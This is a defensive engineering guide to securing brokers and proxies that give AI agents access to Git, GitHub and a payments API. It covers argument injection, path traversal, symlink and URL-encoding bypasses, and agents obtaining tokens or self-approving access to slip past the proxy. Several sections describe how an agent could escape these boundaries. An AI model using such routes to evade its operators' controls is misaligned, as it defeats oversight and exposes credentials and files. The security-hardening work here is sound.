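The agent's side should also send the broker a list, so that nobody has to split a line again. The check has to examine the exact list that the program will receive. According to OSV's *GHSA-x2qx-6953-8485* (2026), GitPython, a Python library that runs Git for other programs, checked the options for a clone as the caller had supplied them, then joined them into one string and split that string into arguments. An option string that had passed the check could become several arguments, including an option that the check would have refused. Parsing a URL twice is the same mistake.

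### How a value becomes an option

The operating system passes a program its arguments as a list of strings, without marking which ones are options. Each program identifies the options itself, usually by looking for a leading dash. If the agent supplies a value that starts with a dash, the program may treat it as an option, a problem called argument injection that can occur without a shell.

Trail of Bits, a security company, tested AI agent products and reported in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) that most ran commands without a shell, but many did not check the commands' options. Its testers got three popular agents to run arbitrary code through commands that the products had pre-approved as safe.

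Anthropic's own Git server, mcp-server-git, had the fault in its simplest form. Its `git_diff` tool compares the working files with a target, which should be a ref (a name for a commit, such as a branch or a tag). *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, by Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, reproduces the tool's function. The function passed `git diff` an option it had written itself, which set the number of context lines, and then the target exactly as the agent had sent it.

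`git diff` has an `--output` option that writes the comparison to a file. If an agent passed that option as the target of `git_diff`, Git overwrote the file named in it, usually leaving the file empty because there was no difference to report. An operator who permitted `git_diff` because comparing versions sounds harmless had given the agent a way to destroy any file the server could write to. The flaw is CVE-2025-68144.

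OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026) records the same fault in the `git_checkout` tool and describes the fix for both. The server now refuses any value that starts with a dash. It looks up any other value with `rev_parse` and refuses it unless it resolves to a real ref.

The proxy needs both the lookup and the dash check. A branch can have a name that looks like an option, and the lookup alone would accept it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/GitPython package* describes a hostile repository that gives its default branch such a name. A program that clones the repository and checks out that branch then returns the contents of a local file. The lookup is still needed after the dash check because `git diff` also accepts file names in that position. Refusing dashes barely limits the agent, which can write the previous branch's name instead of using Git's single-dash shorthand for it.

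Cyata reported flaws in the server's path handling to Anthropic in June 2025, and Anthropic closed the report as informative a day later. Cyata reported the argument injection in a second report on 6 July. Anthropic accepted that report in September and committed the fix on 17 December. NVD's original entry, *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, but the later OSV record lists 2025.12.18, so operators should require 2025.12.18.

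### The same fault in a second project

Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, told The Hacker News that Anthropic's server was "the one developers are expected to copy". But on 4 September 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic fixed its server, the same fault became public in git-mcp-server, which had patched its shell injection flaw the year before.

VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-85626, in the `git_log`, `git_diff` and `git_show` tools. None of them checked the agent's ref for a leading dash, so git could again treat the ref as an option and write a file outside the repository. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) lists every version up to 2.15.3 as affected and no fixed version. As of 25 October, HOL, a company that tracks flaws in AI tools, had no report of a fix. Until there is one, an operator can check refs for a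 leading dash before they reach the three tools, or switch the tools off.

VulnCheck rated this flaw 8.7 out of 10, while the flaw in Anthropic's server was rated 6.3 on the same scale, although the harm looks the same. VulnCheck assumed that an attack needs no action by a user and counted the overwritten files as damage to the server itself. The lower rating is based on an attack that needs some user involvement, with the damage counted as harm to other systems. An operator who ranks repairs by score alone would give two nearly identical faults very different priorities.

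### End-of-options markers

Many programs treat the argument `--` as the end of the options and read everything after it as ordinary values. Trail of Bits recommends placing it before any value that comes from the agent. A search tool that runs `rg -F -- VALUE .` searches for `VALUE` as literal text even if it starts with a dash.

Git complicates this because several of its subcommands already use `--` to separate refs from file names. If the broker writes `git diff -- VALUE`, Git reads the value as a file name, not a ref. A ref has to come before the marker, where the marker doesn't protect it. GitLab's *GHSA-956x-8gvw-wg5v* (2026) reports this fault in two GitPython functions, which placed the caller's ref before the marker and never checked it for a dash. Git opened and emptied the named file before it found that the ref was invalid.

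Git has a separate marker for refs, `--end-of-options`, but some subcommands in older releases handled it wrongly. A marker can also get lost when one program starts another. `git pull` runs `git fetch` for part of its work, and GitLab's list of advisories includes a case where a value passed to `git pull` after `--` still took effect as an option.

A marker also has no effect on options that the agent is allowed to send, or on harmful values that aren't options. `main` is a valid branch name, but the agent in the example must not push to it. The broker should use markers wherever the program supports them and still check each value.

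### A table of permitted commands

The stronger design is a table that lists each permitted subcommand with its permitted options and a pattern for every value. The broker refuses any request that matches no entry.

The agent in the example needs two entries, one to fetch other people's changes and one to push its work afterward. The operator also lets it fetch a colleague's pull request, which GitHub publishes under a numbered ref.

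| | `fetch` | `push` |
|---|---|---|
| Options | `--quiet` | `--quiet`, `--dry-run` |
| First value | `origin` | `origin` |
| Second value | `main`, `agent-work`, or `pull/N/head`, where `N` matches `[1-9][0-9]{0,6}` | `agent-work` |
| Anything else | Refuse | Refuse |

After a request matches, the broker writes a new list of arguments from the table and discards the agent's own. For a fetch of pull request 318 and for a push, it would run these two commands:

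```
git fetch --no-tags --no-recurse-submodules https://github.com/acme/shop.git refs/pull/318/head
git push https://github.com/acme/shop.git refs/heads/agent-work:refs/heads/agent-work
```

Only the number 318 depends on the agent's text, and the broker has converted it to an integer and back. The broker does not pass the agent's word `origin` to Git, because Git's settings can map that name to any address. The push command specifies the full destination, so the agent cannot redirect it to another branch.

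Several details decide whether such a table works:

- The first string after `git` must be the subcommand. Git accepts global options before it, and some of them change the repository or the configuration that the subcommand will use.
- A pattern must match the whole value. Many pattern functions accept a match anywhere in the text unless the programmer anchors both ends.
- Each option has one accepted spelling and may appear once. When an option appears twice, Git often obeys the last one. GitLab's list describes a GitPython function in which a caller's option overrode the one that the function had set for itself.
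- Options belong to a subcommand and not to the program as a whole. In `git push`, `-u` records which remote branch a local branch follows. In `git clone`, the same letter names a program for Git to run.

Models often write `git push -u origin agent-work`, which the broker refuses because the entry above doesn't allow `-u`. The operator can add `-u` to the push entry and have the broker accept the flag without passing it to git, or let the agent try again without the flag.

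### Why a list of forbidden options fails

Trail of Bits points out that permitting a whole program and blocking only its dangerous options requires someone to understand every option of every permitted program, and there are hundreds. Programs for searching, testing and comparing files often have an option that writes a file or starts another program, because their human users find that useful.

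GitPython has kept such a list for years, and researchers found several gaps in it during 2026. By default, the library refuses options such as `--upload-pack`, which can make Git start a program of the caller's choosing. OSV's *CVE-2026-42215* describes a check that looked for the name with a hyphen, although Python callers could write it with an underscore. Version 3.1.47 recognised both spellings. But Git also accepts any unambiguous abbreviation of a long option, so a shortened name, which was not on the list, still worked, as GitLab's *GHSA-2f96-g7mh-g2hx* (2026) explains. The check also missed short options written together with their value. Version 3.1.51 dealt with the abbreviations in July.

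Other gaps were options missing from the list. Three days after the advisory on abbreviations, GitLab's *GHSA-6p8h-3wgx-97gf* (2026) reported one, `--template`, which copies hooks (programs that Git runs at set moments) into a new repository, where one of them runs during the clone. In August, GitLab's *GHSA-539m-9xh6-q6rr* (2026) reported two options of `git archive` that let a caller read local files, and commented that "the guard is present and working; the denylist it consults is incomplete". Later that month, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3788* (2026) described a list for `git blame` that included the options that write files but omitted those that read them.

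GitLab's *GHSA-3f7w-8rr8-f37f* (2026) reports that a systematic search found 14 places where the library passed a caller's options to Git without checking them against its list. A broker can avoid this fault by starting every program through one function that contains the check.

The comparison is slightly unfair to GitPython, a general library whose callers legitimately need most of Git's options. Its maintainers could not have used a table with two entries the way a broker's operator can.

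Even a complete list of dangerous options goes out of date. Git introduced `--pathspec-from-file`, an option that reads file names from a file, in 2020, so a list written in 2019 could not have included it. GitLab's advisories show that in 2026 a caller could use this option to make GitPython return a whole file inside an error message. With a table of permitted options, an option added by an upgrade stays blocked until the operator adds it to the table.

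The ShadowGit MCP Server, a Git server for agents that is meant to be read-only, went through the same process in two days. Its changelog (blade47, 2025, *ShadowGit MCP Server*) shows that a release on 4 September 2025 blocked dangerous arguments. The first release the next day also blocked two options that point Git at a different repository. A second release that day blocked `-C`, which changes the directory, and removed `branch`, `tag` and `reflog` from the permitted subcommands because they can also delete things.

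### Configuration files as hidden input

A command can match the table exactly and still do something the operator did not expect, because programs take instructions from places other than their arguments.

Git reads settings from the repository it works in, and some of those settings name programs for Git to run. Cyata used one of them, the filter, which transforms files as Git stages them or checks them out. Git reads the filter's command from the repository's configuration file and runs it through a shell. An agent that could write to this file through another tool could therefore make `git add` run any program. Hooks, the SSH command and the credential helper (a program that supplies passwords) raise the same problem.

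If the broker runs Git in a directory it shares with the agent's container, programs named in the repository's configuration start on the host with the operator's access, even though the command's arguments look normal. Git has no option to ignore a repository's own configuration, and overriding the dangerous settings one by one would require another denylist. The broker therefore needs a repository that the agent cannot write to.

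The broker can keep its own copy of `acme/shop` on the host. To push, the stand-in for `git` in the container packs the new commits into a bundle, a single file that holds commits and refs but no settings or hooks. The broker imports the bundle into its copy and pushes from there. For a fetch, the broker sends a bundle back. The copy has no working files, so filters never run. This approach takes more code and disk space than sharing a directory, but it avoids all of these problems.

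The broker should also tell Git explicitly which repository to use, because a program that searches for its configuration may find an attacker's instead. One of GitLab's advisories describes ordinary tracked files that imitate the layout of a Git directory, so that GitPython reads the repository's contents as its settings.

### Environment variables as hidden input

Every program also receives environment variables, and dozens of them change how Git behaves. Some select the repository or add settings, and others name the program that Git starts to open a connection or edit a message. A broker that copies the agent's variables into the new process lets the agent set all of these.

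The safe starting point is an empty environment to which the broker adds what the program needs. For the example, these variables are enough:

| Variable | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | System directories only | Git finds its helper programs there |
| `GIT_DIR` | The broker's own repository | Git does not search for one |
| `GIT_CONFIG_NOSYSTEM` | `1` | Git skips the machine's settings |
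| `GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL` | A file the operator wrote | Replaces the user's settings |
| `GIT_ALLOW_PROTOCOL` | `https` | Git refuses other transports |
| `GIT_ASKPASS` | A small program of the operator's | Supplies the token when Git asks |

The broker should keep the token out of the command's arguments, because other programs on the same machine can often read those arguments. It should also start Git by its full path, such as `/usr/bin/git`. Until 2023, GitPython on Windows could run a `git.exe` from the repository it was working on, because Windows searches the current directory first.

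GitPython also used to replace variable names in a repository's address with their values before passing the address to Git, so an address that named a secret variable could send the secret to whichever server it pointed to. The maintainers stopped this for cloning, but GitLab's list shows that the function for adding a remote repository still did it. The fix for both is to treat the caller's value as plain text.

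### Subcommands that can do almost anything

Some subcommands are so general that permitting them by name permits most of what the credential allows. For example, `gh api` sends any request the caller chooses to GitHub's API with the operator's token. By default it uses the GET method, which reads, but if the caller adds a single field, it switches to POST, which usually writes. An operator who permits `gh api` for looking up issues without restricting its options has also permitted the caller to create issues.

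Restricting the path and method helps with GitHub's older API. The newer one, GraphQL, uses POST to a single address for both reads and writes, so the broker would also have to examine the request body. That is an HTTP proxy's job, so the policy check on web requests in GitHub's chain for `gh` is a better place to control `gh api`. Without such a second check, the operator should leave `gh api` out of the table and permit `gh issue view` with an issue number.

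`git submodule foreach` similarly runs a command in every submodule, and `kubectl exec` runs one inside a container on a server. `gh` also has subcommands that create new subcommands by defining aliases or installing extensions.

### Existing programs or fixed operations

A broker can run existing programs or offer a few fixed operations. dedene's *claw-wrap* documents an open-source broker that runs existing programs. As in Airlock, a stand-in inside the sandbox sends each command to a program on the host. That program checks the command's signature, the time and the user account, and compares the arguments with patterns for blocked operations. It then fetches the credential from a password store, starts the real program with the credential in its environment and streams the output back. The configuration file stays outside the sandbox, and the operator can set environment variables that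 the agent cannot override.

The stand-in reads the signing secret inside the sandbox, so the signature has the same weakness as ZenML's token. Most of the protection therefore depends on the blocked patterns. The documentation's example blocks `delete` followed by `--force`, so it would miss a command with `--force` before `delete` if the program accepts that order.

An operator who gives claw-wrap a GitHub token also has to remember to block `gh auth token`, which exists to print it.

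Starlog's *claw-wrap*, an independent article on the project, shows a configuration that also has patterns for allowed commands, such as `^repo list`. That pattern checks only the start of the command, so any option may follow. The article warns that pattern matching gives only "surface-level protection" unless the broker parses the arguments against the program's real options.

Running existing programs still has advantages. Models have seen many examples of `git` and `gh` and can use them without new instructions. Trail of Bits notes that such programs are fast and well tested, and the broker's author does not have to rewrite them. Adding another program to claw-wrap takes a few lines of configuration, which helps someone who administers servers through an agent and cannot predict which commands the next fault will require.

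A broker with fixed operations exposes a function for each task, such as `push_work` or `read_issue`, and builds the command itself. The agent supplies a few values and no options, so there is much less to check. Trail of Bits considers this design significantly better than a list of safe commands, although less safe than a sandbox. A broker with fixed operations can also be sandboxed. It has to run outside the agent's sandbox, but the operator can put it in its own container with only one repository and one token, which limits the damage from an overwritten file.

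Argument injection is still possible with fixed operations. Anthropic's server and git-mcp-server both offered fixed operations but passed a value through unchecked, and Trail of Bits found the same mistake in a file-search function. Fixed operations reduce the number of values to check, but each remaining value still needs a pattern to be checked against. Somebody also has to write each new operation the agent needs, or the task stops, and operators in a hurry may add a function that runs any command.

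Fixed operations suit the bug-fixing agent better, because it needs the broker only to fetch and push. A stand-in called `git` can accept the commands in the table and run these operations, so the agent does not have to learn anything new. The agent can compare versions, read the log and make commits without a credential, using an ordinary copy of Git inside its sandbox, so its broker would have no `git_diff` operation to protect.

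## Checking file paths and URL paths

Of the three flaws in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's Git server, one was argument injection and the other two involved directories. The server's tools take a `repo_path`, the directory of the repository to work in. An operator can start the server with a `--repository` option that names one repository, and would expect the tools to stay there. But Cyata found that the server opened whatever `repo_path` the agent sent without comparing it with the option. An agent working on the online shop could read any other repository that the server's user account could open.

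This flaw, CVE-2025-68145, is a case of path traversal, in which a caller names a file or URL path that resolves outside the permitted area. The other flaw, CVE-2025-68143, was that `git_init`, the tool that creates repositories, accepted any directory. The remaining tools work only in existing repositories, but an agent could use `git_init` to turn a folder of SSH keys into a repository and then use the other tools to read the files.

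Cyata reported both problems on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, and Anthropic marked the report as informative the next day. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, after a second report from Cyata showed a way to run code, and accepted it on 10 September. The three flaws got CVE numbers and a fix on 17 December. The missing comparison from the June report has its own CVE, with a severity of 6.4 out of 10. An operator who finds that a proxy doesn't enforce a boundary should fix the flaw without waiting for someone to demonstrate the damage.

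GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* explains that Anthropic removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 because the server is meant only for existing repositories. For `repo_path`, MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) describes a new check that resolves the configured repository and the requested path, then refuses the request unless the path is inside the repository. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-68145*, one function runs this check at the start of every tool call, so tools added later get it too. Operators need version 2025.12.18 for this fix, as they do for the argument injection.

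That function checks only `repo_path`. The `git_add` tool takes a list of files to stage, and until version 2026.1.14 it accepted relative paths that led out of the repository. An agent could stage a private file, commit it and push it. Docker's *CVE-2026-27735* traces the flaw to a GitPython function that did not check that paths stayed inside the repository. The server now passes the file names to the Git program, which refuses files outside the repository's directory. A broker that does the same should put the `--` marker before the names.

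GitHub Security Lab's *GHSL-2020-133 Adobe Git server* had already reported this mistake in 2020, in a program that served repositories from a configured root directory but let users reach repositories outside it. Such a program works correctly when users send paths inside the root, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the missing check.

### The file check in order

The broker in the example avoids all this because the operator wrote the repository's location into it. Suppose, though, that the operator later lets the agent read the shop's design documents, which the proxy keeps on the host in `/data/project`. The agent sends a name such as `checkout/refunds.md`, and the proxy handles it as follows:

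1. Refuse an absolute path, a `..` component, a backslash or a control character. On Windows, refuse colons as well, which mark drive letters and hidden data streams.
2. Join the name to the permitted root. Many joining functions discard the root if the second part is an absolute path, which is another reason for step 1.
3. Resolve both the root and the joined path to canonical form. For a file this is the absolute path with no `.` or `..` in it and with every symbolic link replaced by its target.
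4. Compare the two paths one whole component at a time, and refuse the request unless the file's path begins with all the components of the root.
5. Open the file in a way that prevents another program from redirecting the path after step 4.
6. Confirm that the open file is an ordinary file rather than a device or a pipe, and read from that same open file.

Step 4 compares components because a text comparison ignores where a directory's name ends. The text `/data/project-old/keys.txt` begins with the text `/data/project`, so a prefix test accepts it. Split into components, the paths differ at the second one:

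```
permitted:  data / project
requested:  data / project-old / keys.txt
```

In Python, `is_relative_to` makes this comparison, but it treats `..` as an ordinary name and ignores links, so the proxy has to resolve the paths first. The Open Group's *Coverage for src / agent / tools / git.py* shows an agent's Git tool that does this. The tool joins a repository name to a root directory, resolves the result, tests it with `is_relative_to` and returns the resolved path, so later code uses the path that was checked.

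Step 3 matters because of symbolic links, which are files that point to another path. Suppose `/data/project/shared` is a link to `/srv/finance`. The written path `/data/project/shared/salaries.csv` passes the component test, but the operating system opens `/srv/finance/salaries.csv`.

An employee may have made such a link for convenience. Git also stores symbolic links, so checking out a repository can create one. If the proxy shares the directory with the agent's container, the agent can create one too. Inside the container, that link leads to the container's own `/srv/finance`, which probably doesn't exist, but the proxy follows it on the host, where it leads to the real files.

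Links are also why step 1 refuses `..` instead of cancelling it out. A program that simplifies `shared/../notes.md` as text gets `notes.md` in the project. Linux first follows the `shared` link to `/srv/finance`, then goes up one level and arrives at `/srv/notes.md`.

### Anthropic's filesystem server

Anthropic's reference MCP server for files, which lets an agent read and write in directories the operator lists, failed at both comparisons. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, reproduces the code.

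The first flaw, CVE-2025-53110, was that the server checked paths with a text-prefix test. Beber permitted one directory, `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, and asked Claude to list `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. The server returned the listing because the second path begins with the text of the first. It would also have let the agent write there.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, existed even though the server checked symbolic links. The server resolved the requested path and raised an error if the result was outside the permitted directories. But the path to a new file can't be resolved because the file doesn't exist yet, so the programmers had added an error handler that checked the parent directory instead. The handler caught every error, including the one raised for forbidden paths. When a link pointed outside the permitted directories, the handler checked the directory containing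 the link, which was permitted, and returned the original path.

With such a link in place, an agent could read or write any file that the server's user account could. Beber read a system file that controls administrator rights. He also used the server to write a file that made macOS open Calculator at the next login, which showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code.

An error handler for new files should run only when the operating system reports that the file doesn't exist. The server should then resolve the parent directory, compare it with the root, and create the file in that parent directory without following a link. Any other error should end the request.

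Beber found and reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released the patch, version 2025.7.1, on 1 July. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) gives the prefix flaw a severity of 7.3 out of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives the link flaw the same score. The prefix flaw exposed only directories whose names began with the name of an allowed directory, while the link flaw exposed the whole disk if someone could create a link.

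During one test, Claude read a directory, then compared it with the server's list of permitted directories and remarked that the difference might be a security vulnerability.

### Files that change after the check

Even a correct comparison leaves a gap between steps 4 and 5. Another program that can write to the directory may replace the file with a link after the proxy checks the path but before it opens the file. The PyPI page for *fsguard-mcp*, a small open-source server for files and Git, reports that a review of the project demonstrated this with working code. The project's author thinks the gap cannot be closed completely in portable Python.

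On Linux, a proxy can close the gap between checking a path and opening it by calling `openat2` with the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. The proxy passes the kernel an open root directory and a relative path. The kernel follows the path one component at a time, and the call fails if any step leads out of the root, so the check and the opening become a single operation. Go offers similar protection through `os.Root`. Where neither is available, the proxy can open each directory in the path relative to the previous one and refuse symbolic links at every step.

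An easier solution for the design documents is to let only the operator write to `/data/project`, so the agent cannot swap anything there. The gap matters when the agent and the proxy share a working directory, as they often do with coding agents.

Resolving the path also does not detect hard links, which are additional names for the same file rather than pointers to another path. Hard links cannot cross between file systems, so the operator can prevent links to the rest of the disk by putting the shared directory on its own file system.

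Fsguard's reviewers found several ways around a path check that looked complete. An early version checked whether paths to new files were inside the allowed directory before it removed `..` from them. Its tests passed on Windows, which removes `..` by itself, but the check failed on Linux and macOS. Git's `core.worktree` setting, which can point a repository to files in another directory, allowed another bypass. The path check approved the repository's directory, and the Git library then worked in the other one. Fsguard now refuses any repository with that setting and compares the directory the library opened with the one it checked.

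On Windows, the check itself can be dangerous. Resolving a network path, which names another computer, makes Windows contact that computer and try to sign in as the proxy's user. A malicious computer can use the attempt to steal credentials. The proxy therefore has to recognize network paths by their text and refuse them before step 3.

Fsguard criticizes Anthropic for patching each path flaw in its servers with one more text check in one function. That criticism does not fit the `repo_path` fix, which resolves links and runs for every tool. However, the later flaw in `git_add` supports Fsguard's proposal to send every path, from every parameter, through the same check.

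### When the upstream reads a URL path differently

Like file paths, URL paths can contain slashes and `..`, but the proxy cannot check them by resolving them to a file, because only the upstream determines what a URL path refers to.

Suppose the payments API lists the account's API keys at `/v1/keys`, and the operator of the HTTP proxy permits GET requests to any path that begins with `/v1/charges/`. The agent sends a GET request for `/v1/charges/../keys`.

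| Program | How it reads the path | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Text that begins with `/v1/charges/` | Permits the request, adds the payments key and forwards the path unchanged |
| Payments API | `/v1/keys`, after resolving `..` | Accepts the key and returns the list of keys |

Each program follows its own rules correctly. An operator might miss the problem in testing because many HTTP clients resolve `..` before they send a request, so the proxy receives `/v1/keys` and refuses it. But an agent can write a client that sends the path without resolving `..`.

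Until April 2026, the proxy in NVIDIA's OpenShell compared its rules with the path exactly as the agent had written it, then forwarded the path unchanged to an upstream that simplified it (johntmyers, 2026, *fix(sandbox): canonicalize HTTP request-targets before L7 policy evaluation*). An agent could therefore get past any rule that permitted a group of paths. The fix converts the path to canonical form once, then checks that form against the rules and sends it to the upstream.

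Percent-encoding, like dot segments (`.` and `..`), allows the same path to be written in different ways. It replaces a character with a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, so `%2e` is a full stop and `%2F` is a slash. The percent sign itself is encoded as `%25`, so a character can be encoded twice.

| Variation | Example | What some upstreams do |
|---|---|---|
| Dot segment | `/v1/charges/../keys` | Go up one level |
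| Encoded dots | `/v1/charges/%2e%2e/keys` | Decode the dots, then go up |
| Double encoding | `/v1/charges/%252e%252e/keys` | Decode twice, then go up |
| Encoded slash | `/v1%2Fkeys` | Treat `%2F` as a slash |
| Repeated slash | `/v1//keys` | Merge the slashes |
| Letter case | `/V1/Keys` | Ignore the difference |

The last three mostly defeat deny rules. In Alibaba Cloud's example, a rule blocks `/data/secret` but misses `/data//secret` and `/data%2Fsecret`. An allowlist refuses both because neither matches a permitted path. The first three are more dangerous because they start with a permitted path and then leave it, so they also defeat allowlist entries that end in a wildcard.

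The standards don't specify how an upstream should read all of these. RFC 3986 defines how to resolve dot segments, but merging slashes is not part of the HTTP specification, according to the documentation for Envoy, a widely used proxy. The standard clean-up in Envoy's *Path Transformations API* also does not change letter case. OpenCVE's *CVE-2021-29492* records that Envoy versions up to 1.18.2 did not decode encoded slashes, while a server behind Envoy might, so a request could reach a path that a rule had blocked.

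### Refusing unusual spellings

A proxy can repair an unusual path or refuse it. Istio, a system that controls traffic between a company's own services, repairs paths and offers several levels of thoroughness. Red Hat's *Path normalization configuration examples* tells operators to choose the level that matches how the service behind the proxy interprets paths. A company that wrote the service can find that out, but the operator in the example would have to guess how GitHub and the payments company interpret every variation in the table, and either company could change its handling without notice.

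Refusing is safer, and for most APIs it costs little. Both services in the example use paths made of plain segments, so the proxy can require the whole path to match this pattern:

```
(/[A-Za-z0-9_-][A-Za-z0-9._-]*)+
```

Every segment must have at least one character, which excludes repeated slashes, and must not start with a full stop, which excludes `.` and `..`. The pattern does not allow percent signs, so the proxy never decodes anything and double encoding cannot arise. The pattern does accept capitals, so later rules should be case-sensitive to ensure that `/V1/Charges/ch_42` matches none of them.

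OpenShell's fix combines the two approaches. It refuses control characters, encoded slashes and paths that climb above the root, but it resolves other dot segments, merges repeated slashes and forwards the repaired path. This works only if every part of the proxy uses the repaired path. A reviewer found that, for plain HTTP requests, the first draft of the change checked the repaired path but then sent the original. The draft's 24 tests for the new function ran it in isolation, so none checked what reached the upstream. johntmyers corrected the fault and added tests that do. A proxy that refuses unusual paths instead of repairing them would not have had this fault, because it never holds two versions of the path.

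Repairs that delete text are worse, because when a program removes every `../` from a path in one pass, the characters on either side of a deleted piece can form a new `../`.

Some services need unusual paths. The same reviewer pointed out that GitLab's API puts a project's full name into one segment and encodes the slash, as in `group%2Fproject`. OpenShell therefore lets the operator permit encoded slashes for a single endpoint. Traefik's *Encoded Characters* describes a similar design, in which the proxy rejects ambiguous encoded characters by default and has a separate option to allow each one. If the agent needs only one GitLab project, the proxy can write that segment itself and reject any percent signs from the agent.

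Refusing a request because of its path mainly inconveniences carelessly written programs. A client that joins `https://api.payments.example/` to `/v1/charges/ch_42` produces a double slash and has to retry without it.

### Values that the proxy inserts into a path

A proxy with fixed operations builds the path itself, which removes most, but not all, of these problems. FastMCP, a framework for writing MCP servers, can create tools from an API's description. The description contains templates such as `/api/v1/users/{user_id}`, and the agent fills in the part in braces.

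FastMCP inserted that value without encoding it and passed the result to a function that resolves `..`, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026) explains. A value containing slashes and dots could move the request from the permitted part of the API to any other path on the same host, and the server still attached its own credential. GitLab's entry rates the flaw's severity 10 out of 10. Version 3.2.0 fixes it.

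GitLab's published fix percent-encodes each value before inserting it, so that a slash counts as part of the value. This is necessary but has two gaps. Python's encoding function leaves full stops unchanged, so a value of `..` would still remove one segment of the path. An upstream that decodes `%2F` early would also undo the protection. Requiring the whole value to match a pattern avoids both problems. For example, a charge identifier that matches `ch_[A-Za-z0-9]{1,40}` in full contains no full stops and no characters that need encoding.

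### Rules on method and path together

A request's effect depends on its method as well as its path. In GitHub's API, a GET request to an issue's path reads the issue and a PATCH request edits it, so a rule that allows the path alone would permit both. A rule that permits every GET request, whatever its path, would let the agent read everything the token gives access to.

If the operator sends both kinds of lookup through the HTTP proxy, two rules are enough:

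| Host | Method | Path |
|---|---|---|
| `api.payments.example` | GET | `/v1/charges/ID`, where `ID` matches `ch_[A-Za-z0-9]{1,40}` |
| `api.github.com` | GET | `/repos/acme/shop/issues/N`, where `N` matches `[1-9][0-9]{0,6}` |

Each pattern has to match the entire path. A rule that tested only whether the path starts with `/repos/acme/shop` would also accept `/repos/acme/shop-admin`, the same mistake as in Anthropic's filesystem server.

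The HTTP method also needs a canonical form. Istio's *Authorization Policy Normalization* describes a proxy that rejects any method not in capital letters. Some web frameworks let a client replace the method through a header such as `X-HTTP-Method-Override`, so a request that arrives as POST can be handled as DELETE. The proxy should remove such headers.

Istio ignores everything after the question mark in a URL when it compares paths, but the service behind it still receives that part. The two lookups in the example need no query parameters, so the proxy can refuse any URL that has them. For other operations, it should accept only listed parameter names and values.

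Wildcards are useful when the operator cannot list the paths in advance. NVIDIA's *Policy advisor* shows a rule that permits PUT requests under `/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/**`. In GitHub's API, such requests write files, so an agent with this rule can edit the documentation but not the code. The rule doesn't limit which branch the agent can write to, because the branch's name goes in the request body. If the body doesn't name a branch, GitHub uses the default one.

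Two settings can disable path rules without warning. The first is in OpenShell, whose proxy inspects requests only for endpoints that declare a protocol. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* says the proxy passes other connections through as plain TCP, so it can't check their methods or paths. The second is in a credential proxy whose source is published on Docs.rs, a documentation host for Rust programs. It refuses unmatched requests if its rule list has entries but permits every request if the list is empty. According to a comment in the code, this is for compatibility with older versions. An empty list should block all requests, because otherwise an operator who deletes the last rule to cut off an agent's access would give the agent the whole API.

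### Administrative and token-issuing paths

Some paths create a new credential. GitHub has one that issues access tokens for an installed app, and another that adds a deploy key, an SSH key that grants access to a single repository. An agent that obtains a token this way can bypass the proxy, which then neither checks nor logs the requests made with that token. The token keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the operator fixes the rule that let the agent obtain it.

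Administrative paths are also dangerous because requests to them can change the conditions that the proxy's other rules depend on. For example, the operator may rely on GitHub's branch protection as a second safeguard for `main`. A single permitted request that removes this protection, invites a new collaborator or registers a webhook (an address to which GitHub sends a message about each event) can do lasting harm.

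The two exact rules in the table match none of these paths. A rule such as `/repos/acme/shop/**` matches several, because GitHub puts a repository's deploy keys, webhooks and collaborators under the same prefix as its issues. An operator who uses such a wildcard should add rules that explicitly refuse those paths, since refusals take priority over any permission. These rules will miss paths that GitHub adds later, so the operator should also use a token without administrative rights where GitHub offers one. GitHub will then refuse administrative requests that the proxy lets through by mistake.

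The proxy's own controls need the same protection. In OpenShell, a person on the host, outside the sandbox, reviews requests for new access. A proxy that offers its settings or approvals over HTTP should use an address that the agent's network cannot reach, because an agent that can approve its own requests can permit any path.

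## Checking the contents of a permitted request

A request can have a permitted host, method and path and still do something the operator never wanted. Suppose a bug charged some of the shop's customers twice, and the operator lets the agent refund them through the HTTP proxy. Every refund is a POST request to `/v1/refunds`, and a number in the body determines whether it returns 5 euros or 5,000.

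Every Git push to `acme/shop` over HTTPS goes to the same address, whichever branch it changes, and a database receives harmless and destructive queries over the same connection. The proxy therefore has to parse the body of each request as well as check its destination.

### JSON bodies

The payments API expects JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. The operator can describe an acceptable body in a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may have. This one uses JSON Schema, a common notation, and gives amounts in cents:

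```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "charge": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^ch_[A-Za-z0-9]{1,40}$"},
    "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5000},
    "reason": {"enum": ["duplicate"]},
    "note":   {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}
  },
  "required": ["charge", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The proxy refuses any body that breaks these rules. The maximum limits a refund to 50 euros. The `required` line is important because some payments APIs refund the whole charge when the amount is missing.

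The last line rejects unknown fields, which JSON Schema otherwise accepts. A field the operator doesn't know about might send the money to a different account. Some web frameworks let a body field called `_method` replace the request's HTTP method, and the same line blocks that. Each nested object in a schema needs its own copy of the line.

The note is the weakest part of this schema because a length limit doesn't restrict what the text contains, and 200 characters are enough for a customer's name and address. If nobody reads refund notes, the operator should remove the field.

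The schema checks each request separately. An agent could send a hundred valid requests for 50-euro refunds, so the proxy also needs a limit on the daily total.

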